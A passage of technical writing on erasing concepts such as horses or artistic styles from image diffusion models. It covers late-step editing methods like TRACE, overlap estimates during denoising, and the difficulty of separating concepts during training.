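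A method can also target particular denoising steps. *TRACE* (2025) combines an edit to cross-attention with fine-tuning that steers the model away from the target only in the late steps. This is meant to leave the early steps, which settle the general composition, largely unchanged. The paper also derives an upper bound on the damage, but the bound excludes prompts related to the target, such as those for donkeys or racetracks, which are the ones where entanglement matters.

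The overlap estimates from an earlier section suggest that late editing would help some targets more than others, because κ̂ fell sharply during denoising for "castle" but not for "horse". By the time of a late edit, castles could be well separated from palaces while horses still overlap with their neighbours. A late edit might also come too late to remove artistic styles, which the model largely settles early in generation.

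### Separating concepts before erasure

All these methods start with a finished model and work around the structure it has already learned, but training can change that structure. In the experiment on six language models, training that kept biology separate reduced the collateral damage from removing it later.

The approach would be harder to apply to an image generator. Its developer would have to decide before training which concepts might need erasing, but artists and celebrities usually complain after release. The developer would also need to know which training images contain each concept. Captions are unreliable for this, as the example of watermarks shows. A photograph of horses captioned "a day at the races" would not be identified as containing horses, so the rest of the network would still learn about horses from it.

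Even a method that separated concepts perfectly would lose some fidelity, because removing every horse also changes images that included horses when the prompt didn't ask for them. Such a method could erase horses without damaging images of donkeys, but the developer would still have to decide what a racetrack should look like without horses.
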